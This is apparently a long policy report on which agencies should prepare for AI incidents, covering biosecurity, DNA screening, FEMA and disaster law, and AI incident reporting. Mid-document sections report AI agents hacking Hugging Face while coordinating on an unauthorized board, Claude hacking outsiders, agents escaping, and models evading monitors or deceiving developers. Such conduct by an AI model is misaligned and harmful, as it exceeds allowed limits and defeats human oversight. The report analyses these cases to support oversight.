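Anthropic's decisions about its own models are more recent evidence. The company has one risk threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

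Reaching the lower threshold does not prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

On a cautious view, this uncertainty is a reason to act. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Models are improving quickly, and an AI-assisted pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone had conclusive evidence of the danger.

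Skeptics stress how hard it is to get from a design to a working pathogen. War on the Rocks cites a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that AI systems could not model biological interactions well enough to design self-replicating pathogens from scratch. Researchers at the Arc Institute found that a bacterial genome designed by Evo 2 lacked critical elements and would probably not work. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone must physically make and test a design to learn whether it has any practical use.

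The skeptics' evidence on novel pathogens is old for this field, though Anthropic's November judgment supports the same conclusion. That evidence is less relevant to existing pathogens, for which an attacker needs laboratory skill more than a new design. For existing pathogens, the trial supports the skeptics' view for mid-2025 models and beginners, while the lower threshold supports caution about newer models. Neither establishes how likely an attack is.

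A government doesn't have to settle it before acting. Suppose that a pandemic costs $2 trillion and that the chance of a natural one is 2 percent a year. Surveillance and protective equipment cost $1 billion a year and reduce the losses from any pandemic by 5 percent. DNA screening costs $50 million a year and prevents a fifth of AI-assisted pandemics. With these invented figures, the expected yearly savings are:

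| Yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic | Surveillance and equipment | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $2.02 billion | $80 million |
| 0.2% | $2.2 billion | $800 million |
| 1% | $3 billion | $4 billion |

Surveillance and equipment are worth buying in every row of the table, and would be even if AI added no risk. The value of screening depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of an AI-enabled attack, but screening is cheap enough to pay for itself unless that chance is below one in 8,000 a year. The calculation leaves out the non-AI attacks that screening would prevent.

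A health ministry should therefore buy them anyway, in which case AI resilience work would add no further benefit. In practice, governments often underspend on preparedness, and fear of AI may lead them to spend more.

### AI in American preparedness law

In February 2025, Senators Ted Budd and Edward Markey introduced *S. 501*, which would require the health secretary to write a strategy for AI threats to public health. According to PolicySoup's summary, *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats*, the secretary would have 180 days to set out a preparedness framework, assign duties, choose measures of progress and identify missing capabilities. An earlier version failed in the previous Congress, and this one was still in committee in June 2026. Another bill, held in the legislative archive AGORA, would have the health department's senior preparedness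 official assess AI threats and take steps to address them.

Assigning duties and measures would help to prevent dilution, but the first result would still be only a policy output.

The main US preparedness statute, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, covers programs such as the national stockpile of medical supplies, the development of vaccines and drugs, and emergency medical teams. Congress passed it in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. Many of its provisions expired in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), and Congress extended several of them only until September 30, 2025.

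U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) announced a bipartisan renewal bill on November 24. Her Republican co-sponsor, Neal Dunn, a physician, said that "preparedness requires more than a plan on paper." He and Trahan presented the bill as protection against natural disasters, biological and other weapons, and emerging health threats, a description broad enough to include an AI-assisted pathogen, though it does not name one.

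The lapse did not end the programs, because Congress can fund a program whose authorization has expired. Congress continued to pay for the preparedness grants, though their value has fallen since 2002. But an expired law makes it harder for health departments and vaccine manufacturers to plan. An agency in this position already has much unfinished work before it takes on AI.

### Screening rules for synthetic DNA

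Screening has gone further than any of these bills, though slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American practice to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding but relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace it.

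The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, it will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

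- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a tool that NIST has verified
- check who their customers are
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years

The new machines must also refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules could lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. These penalties make the policy much stronger than the cyber agencies' voluntary advice on AI agents.

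The policy still leaves large gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later administration can revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes several American experts on the policy's weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not cover machines already in use and that there are other ways to modify DNA. The Senate and the House both have bipartisan screening bills, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier.

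Funding is another weakness. NIST must write the standards, test the screening tools and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, but only "subject to the availability of funding." Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. By early December 2026, the government had adopted a strong policy but had not secured the money or put most of the rules into practice.

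The European Union may eventually cover more buyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in January that the European Commission had included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology bill. A Commission proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and member governments adopt it. Britain has taken a different approach by funding a £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory, which it announced in October with OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory could give British health officials regular contact with developers, but it is too new to have a track record.

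### Who hears from the developers

Health departments have a small role in American screening policy. NIST sets the standards, and verified screening tools report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. This suits a criminal investigation, but a health department could not look for the pathogen or check its drug stocks until the FBI passed on the warning.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy also places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favor of mandatory DNA screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This position was easy for them to take because other companies would do most of the work, though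 that doesn't make it wrong.

Changes of government also make this harder. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that growing fears about AI have led the administration to revive biosecurity work, years after slashing related departments. The revival may last only as long as those fears do. Legal authority has not always protected such work either. Congress wrote a presidential advisory council on antibiotic resistance into the preparedness act in 2019, but the microbiologists' society ASM complained that the council had not met since early 2025.

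Some experts conclude that existing agencies need a specialized body beside them. In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists argued that piecemeal reform could not fix American biosecurity, and supported a Senate bill that would take a first step toward a consolidated, dedicated capability. Sherwood Randall proposes a smaller change, a biosecurity team inside the health department that would coordinate across government. The smaller change fits the problem better because hospitals and laboratories would have to do most of the work under either arrangement, and they mainly lack someone who hears from AI developers and DNA suppliers and can tell them what to prepare for.

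Such a team would need to know in advance when to act. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, and that voluntary safeguards are not enough. A developer's risk threshold could be one such trigger. For example, if a company concluded that a model could help make a known pathogen, the team could check that public laboratories could detect that pathogen and that hospitals had enough protective equipment. If a model reached the threshold for novel weapons, the team could bring forward spending on metagenomic sequencing and adaptable vaccines. This would work only if the company told the health department before release, but as of mid-November 2026 Congress had passed no law giving a federal agency broad authority over AI developers.

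## Emergency-management agencies as hosts

Emergency managers can find beds for a hospital's patients without knowing why its computers failed. They can therefore help in almost any AI incident that hurts people, but they can do little about the AI system responsible. In the United States, they are also limited as hosts because Congress wrote the main disaster-relief law largely around natural disasters, and because FEMA, the national agency, has lost thousands of staff since January 2025 while politicians argued over whether it should exist.

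### Planning for consequences

All-hazards planning is based on the fact that very different disasters leave people with similar needs. A typical plan has three layers. The base plan sets out who is in charge and how to ask for help. Annexes cover functions such as warning, transport and shelter, and supplements cover what is specific to one hazard, such as radiation. To prepare for AI incidents, planners would write another supplement and keep most of the existing plan.

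In a week-long hospital outage, the emergency manager would open an operations center where hospitals, ambulance crews, utilities and police could work from the same information. The agency would tell the public which emergency rooms were open, find shelter for patients who could not safely go home, and bring in radios, generators and medicine. Afterwards it would help pay for overtime and repairs. An earlier edition of the *National Response Framework*, the US government's general plan for emergencies, lists 15 response capabilities, including public warning, transport, mass care and communications. Most would be useful after an attack run by an AI agent, but none would stop the agent.

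An emergency manager moving patients out of a hospital disabled by a cyberattack would need quick advice from someone who understands the attack, because the hospital that takes them in may run the same software and fail next. Emergency plans also tend to assume that a disaster happens in one place, so neighbors can send help. If an AI agent disabled hospitals in twenty states on the same day, each state would want to keep its spare ambulances and generators.

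The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) quotes a common description of American disaster response as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported." FEMA mostly coordinates other federal agencies and pays for recovery, so a county or state office would handle most of the response to an AI incident.

### What the Stafford Act covers

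Most federal disaster aid depends on a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act. An emergency declaration pays mainly for immediate protective work, with a $5 million limit that the president can exceed if needed. A major disaster declaration can also pay for rebuilding.

Until 1988, both definitions included any "other catastrophe." President Carter drew controversy by declaring emergencies over chemical waste leaking into homes at Love Canal, New York, and over the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida. Congress then narrowed the definition of a major disaster to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions of any cause. An emergency can still be any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives or protect property, health and safety.

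No president has had to apply these definitions to an AI incident. On a plain reading, they would work out roughly as follows:

| Incident | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent shuts down a state's hospital networks | Possible | Unlikely, because nothing burned, flooded or exploded |
| An AI agent blacks out a power grid in winter | Possible | Doubtful, unless the blackout leads to fires or floods |
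| An AI agent causes an explosion at a chemical plant | Possible | Possible, because the cause of an explosion does not matter |
| An AI-assisted pathogen spreads | Possible | Uncertain |

It is uncertain whether an engineered virus would qualify for a major disaster declaration. The government approved these declarations for COVID-19 in every state, the first time it had done so for an infectious disease. Officials could treat an engineered virus the same way, but an opponent could argue that it was not a natural catastrophe.

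Two AI incidents could therefore do equal harm but qualify for different aid because only one started a fire. A hospital that lost its records might need help with months of expensive rebuilding, the kind of help an emergency declaration provides least.

Meeting the definition does not guarantee aid either, because the president alone decides. After a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, the government declared an emergency and then a major disaster. But President Clinton refused a major disaster declaration after TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, and President Biden refused one after a train carrying hazardous materials derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

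These decisions have recently become harder to predict. Government Executive's *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* cites a March 2026 Politico analysis which found that President Trump had approved 89 percent of requests from Republican-led states and 23 percent of those from Democratic-led states. Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) reports that the Associated Press found a similar pattern, as well as slower approvals. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, doubts that the pattern is simply political. Many of the rejected requests were for snow, which the administration no longer wants to pay for and which falls more on northern, often Democratic, states. Fugate had not seen the administration refuse aid for a catastrophic disaster.

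If Fugate is right, a state would probably get help after an attack that closed most of its hospitals, but would now have to handle a smaller event, like the two-day disruption in New Mexico, on its own. Lynn Budd, who heads the association of state emergency-management directors, said states had never really been told why a request failed. That makes it hard for a state to decide how much to save for an AI incident.

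### Responses outside the act

The federal government can still respond without a declaration. The Congressional Research Service examined cases from FEMA's early years to 2024, several of which resemble an AI incident in having a human or technical cause:

| Case | Who led | What FEMA did |
|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Other agencies, after the president refused an emergency declaration | Almost nothing beyond membership of a national response team |
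| Y2K computer problem, 1998–99 | A presidential council | Led planning for the emergency services |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Unclear at first | Advised the Capitol Police |
| Ebola, 2014 | Health agencies | Supplied a coordinator in Dallas, planned for wider spread and trained health workers |
| East Palestine derailment, 2023 | The Environmental Protection Agency | Sent a response team and a recovery coordinator |

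Y2K is the closest precedent for preparing in advance. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so officials feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail in many places at once. FEMA wrote a Y2K supplement to the federal response plan, checked whether emergency services were ready, and worked with states on how to keep operating. Unlike agencies preparing for AI agents, FEMA knew when the failures would come and which defect would cause them. Without a deadline, it is easier to postpone the work. Even then, a FEMA executive told senators that with 31 disasters open the agency was "stretched kind of thin."

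The anthrax attacks show that unclear authority can slow an emergency response. Letters containing anthrax killed five people, and one of the letters reached the Senate. The federal plan put the FBI in charge of the investigation and FEMA in charge of managing the consequences, but officials did not consciously follow it, and many did not know it could help them. The Capitol Police ran the Senate response for the first days without a formal command structure, then hired an outside consultant as incident commander. A 2002 report credited the consultant with an effective response but found that the initial confusion had slowed it.

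The government has since written clearer rules. Under a 2003 presidential directive, the homeland security secretary must coordinate the federal response if a federal agency asks for help, if overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for help, if more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved, or if the president orders it. An AI-run attack on hospitals would almost certainly qualify, because it would involve the FBI, CISA and the health department within hours. Under a 2016 directive, the president can name a lead agency or the agencies involved can agree on one. FEMA can then lend its staff and methods to that agency.

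These rules leave two difficulties in an AI incident. The first is choosing who leads. CISA would see a cyberattack, the health department a shortage of hospital care and the FBI a crime, and the model's developer might not deal regularly with any of them. The agencies could agree on a leader in minutes or argue for a day, and an AI agent can cross a hospital's network in much less than a day.

The other difficulty is money. A federal agency that asks for FEMA's help outside the Stafford Act normally has to reimburse FEMA. If CISA led the response, it would have to pay from a budget that the White House has tried to cut. The arrangement also covers only help between federal agencies, so states and counties could receive federal coordination and still have to pay their own costs, such as overtime for ambulance crews.

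Two good plans can also conflict. After the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in 2010, the law on oil spills put federal officials in charge, while the general response framework starts with local authorities and builds upward. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, warned that trying to reconcile the two during a disaster would likely worsen the response. An AI attack on hospitals could create a similar conflict between the national cyber plan and the general framework. Officials could check for this cheaply by running one exercise under both plans and seeing who gives orders to the hospital.

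### FEMA's mission and its staff

President Trump suggested early in 2025 that FEMA might "go away," and his homeland security secretary at the time, Kristi Noem, promised to eliminate it. *He tried to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026) reports that David Richardson, who led the agency for part of that year and tried to shrink it drastically, now says the administration has given up on abolishing it. The administration fired Cameron Hamilton as acting head in May 2025 after he said the agency should survive, but he returned as administrator on August 7, 2026 (FEMA, 2026). FEMA's announcement described the agency's mission as being a "lean, deployable disaster force."

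In late September, Hamilton issued a memorandum that narrowed the definition of emergency management to strategically coordinating the emergency services to protect lives, property and "continuity of operations." Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reported that it took effect immediately. IAEM's *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007) gives the older professional definition, which is creating a framework in which communities "reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters." That definition covers all hazards and all phases, including the years before a disaster.

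The phrase "continuity of operations" describes fairly well what a hospital needs during an AI-run attack, but helping the hospital rehearse a week without computers fits the new definition less easily. Federal law still makes FEMA responsible for preparedness and reducing future damage as well as response, and a memorandum cannot change that. But staff will notice which of these duties their administrator mentions, and preparation for AI is the kind of work that suffers when superiors reward something else.

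Bloomberg's *Trump’s FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026) reported that FEMA had already closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division in September 2025, and a FEMA spokesperson confirmed the closure. The division helped the public prepare for snow, floods and hurricanes. A household with a week's medicine and a battery radio copes better with any outage, including one caused by AI, so the closure also removed a cheap source of AI resilience.

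The administration wants states to take over more of the work of emergency management. The president's FEMA review council published its final report on May 7, 2026, with ten main recommendations and more than 150 associated actions, according to KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026). The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* notes that the proposals would give states and local governments more responsibility and warns that smaller communities could struggle without more funding. Republican leaders in Congress supported the report and Democrats attacked it. The need for some kind of reform has broader support, and the American Society of Civil Engineers' *FEMA Reform Proposal Signals Major Shift in Disaster Policy* points to a bipartisan bill that a House committee approved in September 2025.

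On October 20, FEMA chief Hamilton told state officials to build enough money and capacity to handle most disasters without federal help. *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026) quotes a recording obtained by Politico in which Hamilton said changes could begin within six months. FEMA also plans "national mutual aid," in which states help one another recover. In *Last Chance* (2026), Richardson, who wants much deeper cuts, predicts that the plan will fail because officials fear bad headlines and states depend on federal money.

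Few states are ready to take over FEMA's responsibilities. Tennessee's governor asked for $100 million for a state recovery fund, and legislators approved $44.2 million. Mutual aid between states would work for an attack on one state's hospitals, as it does for a tornado, but it would be of little use if many states were attacked at once. This is one of the ways an AI incident could differ most from a weather disaster. Federal staff and equipment held in reserve are most useful in that case, so the shift to the states removes the part of FEMA that AI resilience would need.

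FEMA has also lost more than 5,000 full-time employees since January 2025, according to *Stretched Thin* (2026), a report by Democratic staff on the House Transportation subcommittee that oversees the agency. A hiring freeze kept FEMA from replacing them until May 2026. Beginning in August 2025, the Department of Homeland Security also used FEMA staff for immigration enforcement, where they helped recruit officers, manage detention centers and plan raids. A national team that normally runs disaster responses went to the border agency's headquarters.

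The report is partisan, relies partly on anonymous witnesses, and gives too little support for its claims about motives and lawbreaking. But FEMA itself confirmed the central fact in a written answer to GAO, saying its personnel had provided "operational planning support for executing arrests, raids, and patrols," along with data entry and transport. FEMA called them volunteers. The Democrats reply that some were temporary workers who could keep their jobs by volunteering, at a time when the agency was refusing to renew many other contracts.

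Earlier administrations also borrowed FEMA staff. Its response teams spent 502 deployment days on missions outside the Stafford Act between 2014 and 2021, many of them at the border, and FEMA warned that the missions made it less ready for disasters. The Democrats argue that the recent work lasted longer and was the first such work that was not humanitarian.

Congress had tried to prevent such diversions. After Hurricane Katrina, it barred the Department of Homeland Security from giving any FEMA asset or function to the "principal and continuing use" of another part of the department. Congress had given the Coast Guard almost the same protection in the merger that created the department, but the Coast Guard's older missions still lost resources. Both provisions allow temporary assignments that do not reduce an agency's capability, and the department can usually claim that an assignment meets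 that test. The Democratic staff want enforceable penalties. Because a ban on "reducing capability" leaves the agency to judge its own compliance, a law that reserves staff for AI incidents would need a number that outsiders can check, such as twenty trained people available at all times.

Evidence from outside the committee also suggests that FEMA was overstretched. GAO found that FEMA began the 2025 hurricane season with 12 percent of its incident-management workforce available. It had 710 open emergencies and disasters, up from 495 three years before. These figures are from one day in a bad year, and disasters stay open for a long time while FEMA finishes paying for repairs.

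The agency has begun to recover since then. Fugate said in September 2026 that it was filling posts and restoring programs, and called this "a return to regular order." Budd also welcomed Hamilton's appointment. Juliette Kayyem of Harvard, another former Obama official, thought FEMA's foundation seemed stronger than six months earlier. Fugate and Kayyem are not allies of the administration, which makes their approval somewhat more credible. But new recruits cannot quickly replace senior staff who had managed large disasters, and Hamilton's October speech suggests that the agency will have a smaller job. It could still host a few AI specialists and add an AI supplement to its plans. A government that wanted FEMA to prepare hospitals across the country would first have to reverse its current policy.

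### Where AI incident reports go

California has given an emergency agency a direct part in AI oversight. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes developers of the most capable models report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office also receives summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. New York and the European Union chose other recipients:

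| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

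New York's legislature first voted to send the reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. The final agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul moved them to the financial regulator, which supervises large companies but does not run operations centers or coordinate ambulances. The European code's two-day limit applies when a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and its longer limits cover security breaches, deaths and other serious harm.

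A report filed 15 days after an incident can help an emergency office revise its plans, but it comes too late to guide a response such as moving patients. California requires notice within 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the developer has to work out which law enforcement or public safety agency is the right one to notify.

SB 53's definition also leaves out many incidents. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer generally has to report a model's misbehavior only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and did so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the escapes that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 may not have met these conditions, even when an agent hacked a real organization. Emergency planners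 could learn the most from these incidents before anybody is hurt.

The public cannot yet tell what reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law and the office's yearly summaries, which must be anonymous, begin in 2027. New York's reporting duty has not started, and the European act does not require the AI Office to publish a count. Even if a count were published, a low number could mean that few incidents met the definition, or that developers missed them or did not report them.

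California's choice still has advantages because the Office of Emergency Services already houses the state's cybersecurity center and works with hospitals and counties, so a report could reach the people who would have to act on it. The law allows the office to share reports with other state agencies and the federal government but does not require it to. The law also does not let the office order a developer to shut down a model. The office would be a better host if it had a few people able to assess developers' reports and a duty to issue warnings based on the useful ones.

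### Spreading preparedness across government

The European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 contains 30 key actions and takes an all-hazards approach that covers disasters, pandemics, cyberattacks and war. Under its principle of "preparedness by design," officials are supposed to consider preparedness whenever they write EU policy. This is a form of mainstreaming, and the climate record suggests that it will produce many documents. The Commission's planned minimum preparedness criteria for essential services, including hospitals, could achieve more. Requiring each hospital to show that it could treat patients for several days without its network would protect against AI-run attacks, even if the criterion didn't mention AI. If hospitals only had to have a plan, the strategy would repeat the gap between outputs and outcomes.

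Britain starts from a list of specific risks, the National Risk Register, which describes a reasonable worst case for each acute risk and rates its likelihood and impact. A lead department is responsible for preparing for each one. This settles in advance who is in charge, a question that delayed the American response to anthrax, at least for events that resemble a listed risk. The 2023 register included a cyberattack on the health and social care system, so a department already had to plan for the effects of an AI agent disabling hospitals. AI itself was listed as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that the register did not score in the same way. In July 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis.

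The division makes sense for gradual effects, such as growing dependence on AI systems, but works badly for an escaped agent that has to be shut down within a day. Adding one acute scenario, in which an AI agent acts outside its operators' control and disrupts several services at once, would require the government to name a lead department and estimate what it lacks.

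## What existing agencies cannot do, and how dedicated AI bodies have fared

A department named to lead the response to an escaped AI agent would need help. Cyber, health and emergency agencies can between them warn the public, treat patients and restore services, but none of them can test models before release, read a developer's logs after an incident, tell misuse from malfunction, order a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn, or judge whether a developer is losing control of its systems.

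| Task | Access | Skill | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | The model, weeks before customers get it, with and without its safeguards | Getting a model to show the most it can do | To require early access |
| Read a developer's logs | Records of what each agent did and wrote | Following thousands of steps by many agents at once | To make the developer keep the records and hand them over |
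| Tell misuse from malfunction | The user's instructions, the agent's settings and the same version of the model | Rerunning the task to see whether the behavior recurs | To obtain private conversations |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | A list of the services that depend on it | Predicting what will fail when it stops | To order a restriction within hours, under a court's supervision |
| Judge loss of control | Unreleased models and the developer's own monitoring | Weighing evidence that a model may be hiding something | To publish conclusions the developer dislikes |

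Other agencies hold similar powers outside AI. A drug regulator can test a medicine and take it off the market, and police with a warrant can read a suspect's messages. But a law giving a health ministry the same powers over AI would achieve little unless the ministry also had staff who could use them.

### Working out what an agent did

In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. They coordinated the attack on an unauthorized message board. The public account of their reasoning, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came from two of the evaluation group's staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A cyber agency could have traced the intrusion from the victim's side. To explain why the agents did it, investigators also need the agents'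 messages and written reasoning, and experience judging how far to trust that evidence.

The right response depends on why the agent acted as it did. If a criminal directed it, police should look for the criminal. If a company set it up badly, the company should correct the settings. If the model pursued something nobody had asked for, every other customer may be in danger, and someone may have to withdraw the model.

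Companies have an interest in the second explanation. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration," and later retreated from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that includes this episode. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic's first account may have been partly right, since a badly configured test and a model that exploits it can both contribute to an incident. An official without access to the records could not have told Congress how much each contributed.

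Deciding whether to withdraw a model also requires judging how much harm the withdrawal would do. If hospitals use the same model to schedule operations, shutting it down could cancel more operations than the incident did. That is a reason for a high bar, though Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high one for the executive branch. Chatham House recommends writing emergency powers in advance that would let a government demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to courts and transparency rules. The powers would activate automatically under set conditions, but someone would still have to decide whether an incident met them.

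### Two judgments a general agency could not make

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into three jobs: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In December 2026, AISI reported that monitoring was getting harder. Developers use AI systems as monitors, which read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

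Suppose a hospital's monitoring tool raises no alarm about its scheduling agent. The agent may be behaving well, or the tool may no longer detect what matters. A cyber agency could check that the tool was installed and running, but only tests of the particular model behind the agent would distinguish the two cases. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports findings from AISI's testing of models before release, which no cyber, health or emergency agency does. Some of the tests instructed models to evade a monitor, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it unprompted.

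The second example is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and training. METR thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

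If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, it could rise with the next release. An emergency planner would need someone to explain that, because a planner who saw two organizations agree on "low" might reasonably turn to other hazards, such as floods. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither.

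METR, a nonprofit, makes such judgments, so a government could hire outside evaluators instead of relying on its own staff, as it hires engineers to inspect bridges. It would still need a few staff to choose the evaluators, get them access that a company might otherwise refuse, and understand their reports.

### Why specialists are hard to spread thin

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the US government's AI testing center up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). To use invented figures, suppose that a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing and office costs, and that testing a model or investigating an incident takes ten people. With the full $10 million, the center could employ 25 specialists and do two such jobs at once. If the government divided them equally among CISA, the health department and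 FEMA, each would have about eight, too few for either job. If it divided them among the fifty states, there would be one specialist for every two states.

Specialists also need practice. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, or more than one a month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A lone specialist in a regional emergency office might see one serious AI incident a year and would be out of date by the time it happened. Developers are also more likely to give an unreleased model to one secure office than to a dozen, because each additional copy or login is another opportunity for theft.

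Knowledge that changes slowly is easier to distribute. Thousands of hospital technicians can learn to list an agent's accounts and cut off its permissions. A government can train staff across its host agencies to contain an AI system while keeping the people who test and investigate models in one group.

### Three dedicated bodies

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body for advanced AI inside an older institution: Britain's AISI is in the science and technology department, the American center is in NIST, and the EU's AI Office is in the European Commission. In the terms of the climate literature, these bodies are add-ons that lack full independence.

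| | UK AI Security Institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Names | AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | AI Safety Institute until June 2025; then Center for AI Standards and Innovation; by October 2026, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Unchanged |
| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €46.5 million at its start, taken from existing EU funds |
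| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Power over developers | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Can demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies |

The British budget is inferred from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story reporting that the American center gets about one-eighth as much funding as its British counterpart.

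The British and American bodies both survived a change of government. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Labour changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, focused it on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and added a team on criminal misuse that works with the interior ministry. The institute kept its funding and most of its work.

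The American center survived in a weaker form. The Biden administration created it, and the Trump administration renamed it twice and emphasized standards, national security and American competitiveness. A new director took over in April 2026 but lost the job within days. The next resigned after a few months, and in early November the head of NIST was filling in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

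The EU office hasn't faced a comparable test, because the new Commission that took office in December 2024 kept the same president. The office's main protection is the AI Act, which gives the Commission duties that a new president could not cancel alone.

If each body had faced a 20 percent chance of closure every year, as in the earlier model of program funding, the chance of all three lasting roughly three years would have been about 13 percent. With a 10 percent annual chance of closure, it would have been 39 percent. Their survival is weak evidence that 20 percent is too high for a body of this kind. However, the three are well known partly because they survived, and the model counts the American center as a complete success even though it has stopped publishing its findings.

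Congress may give the center a firmer basis. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. An authorization only permits spending, so a later Congress could still appropriate less.

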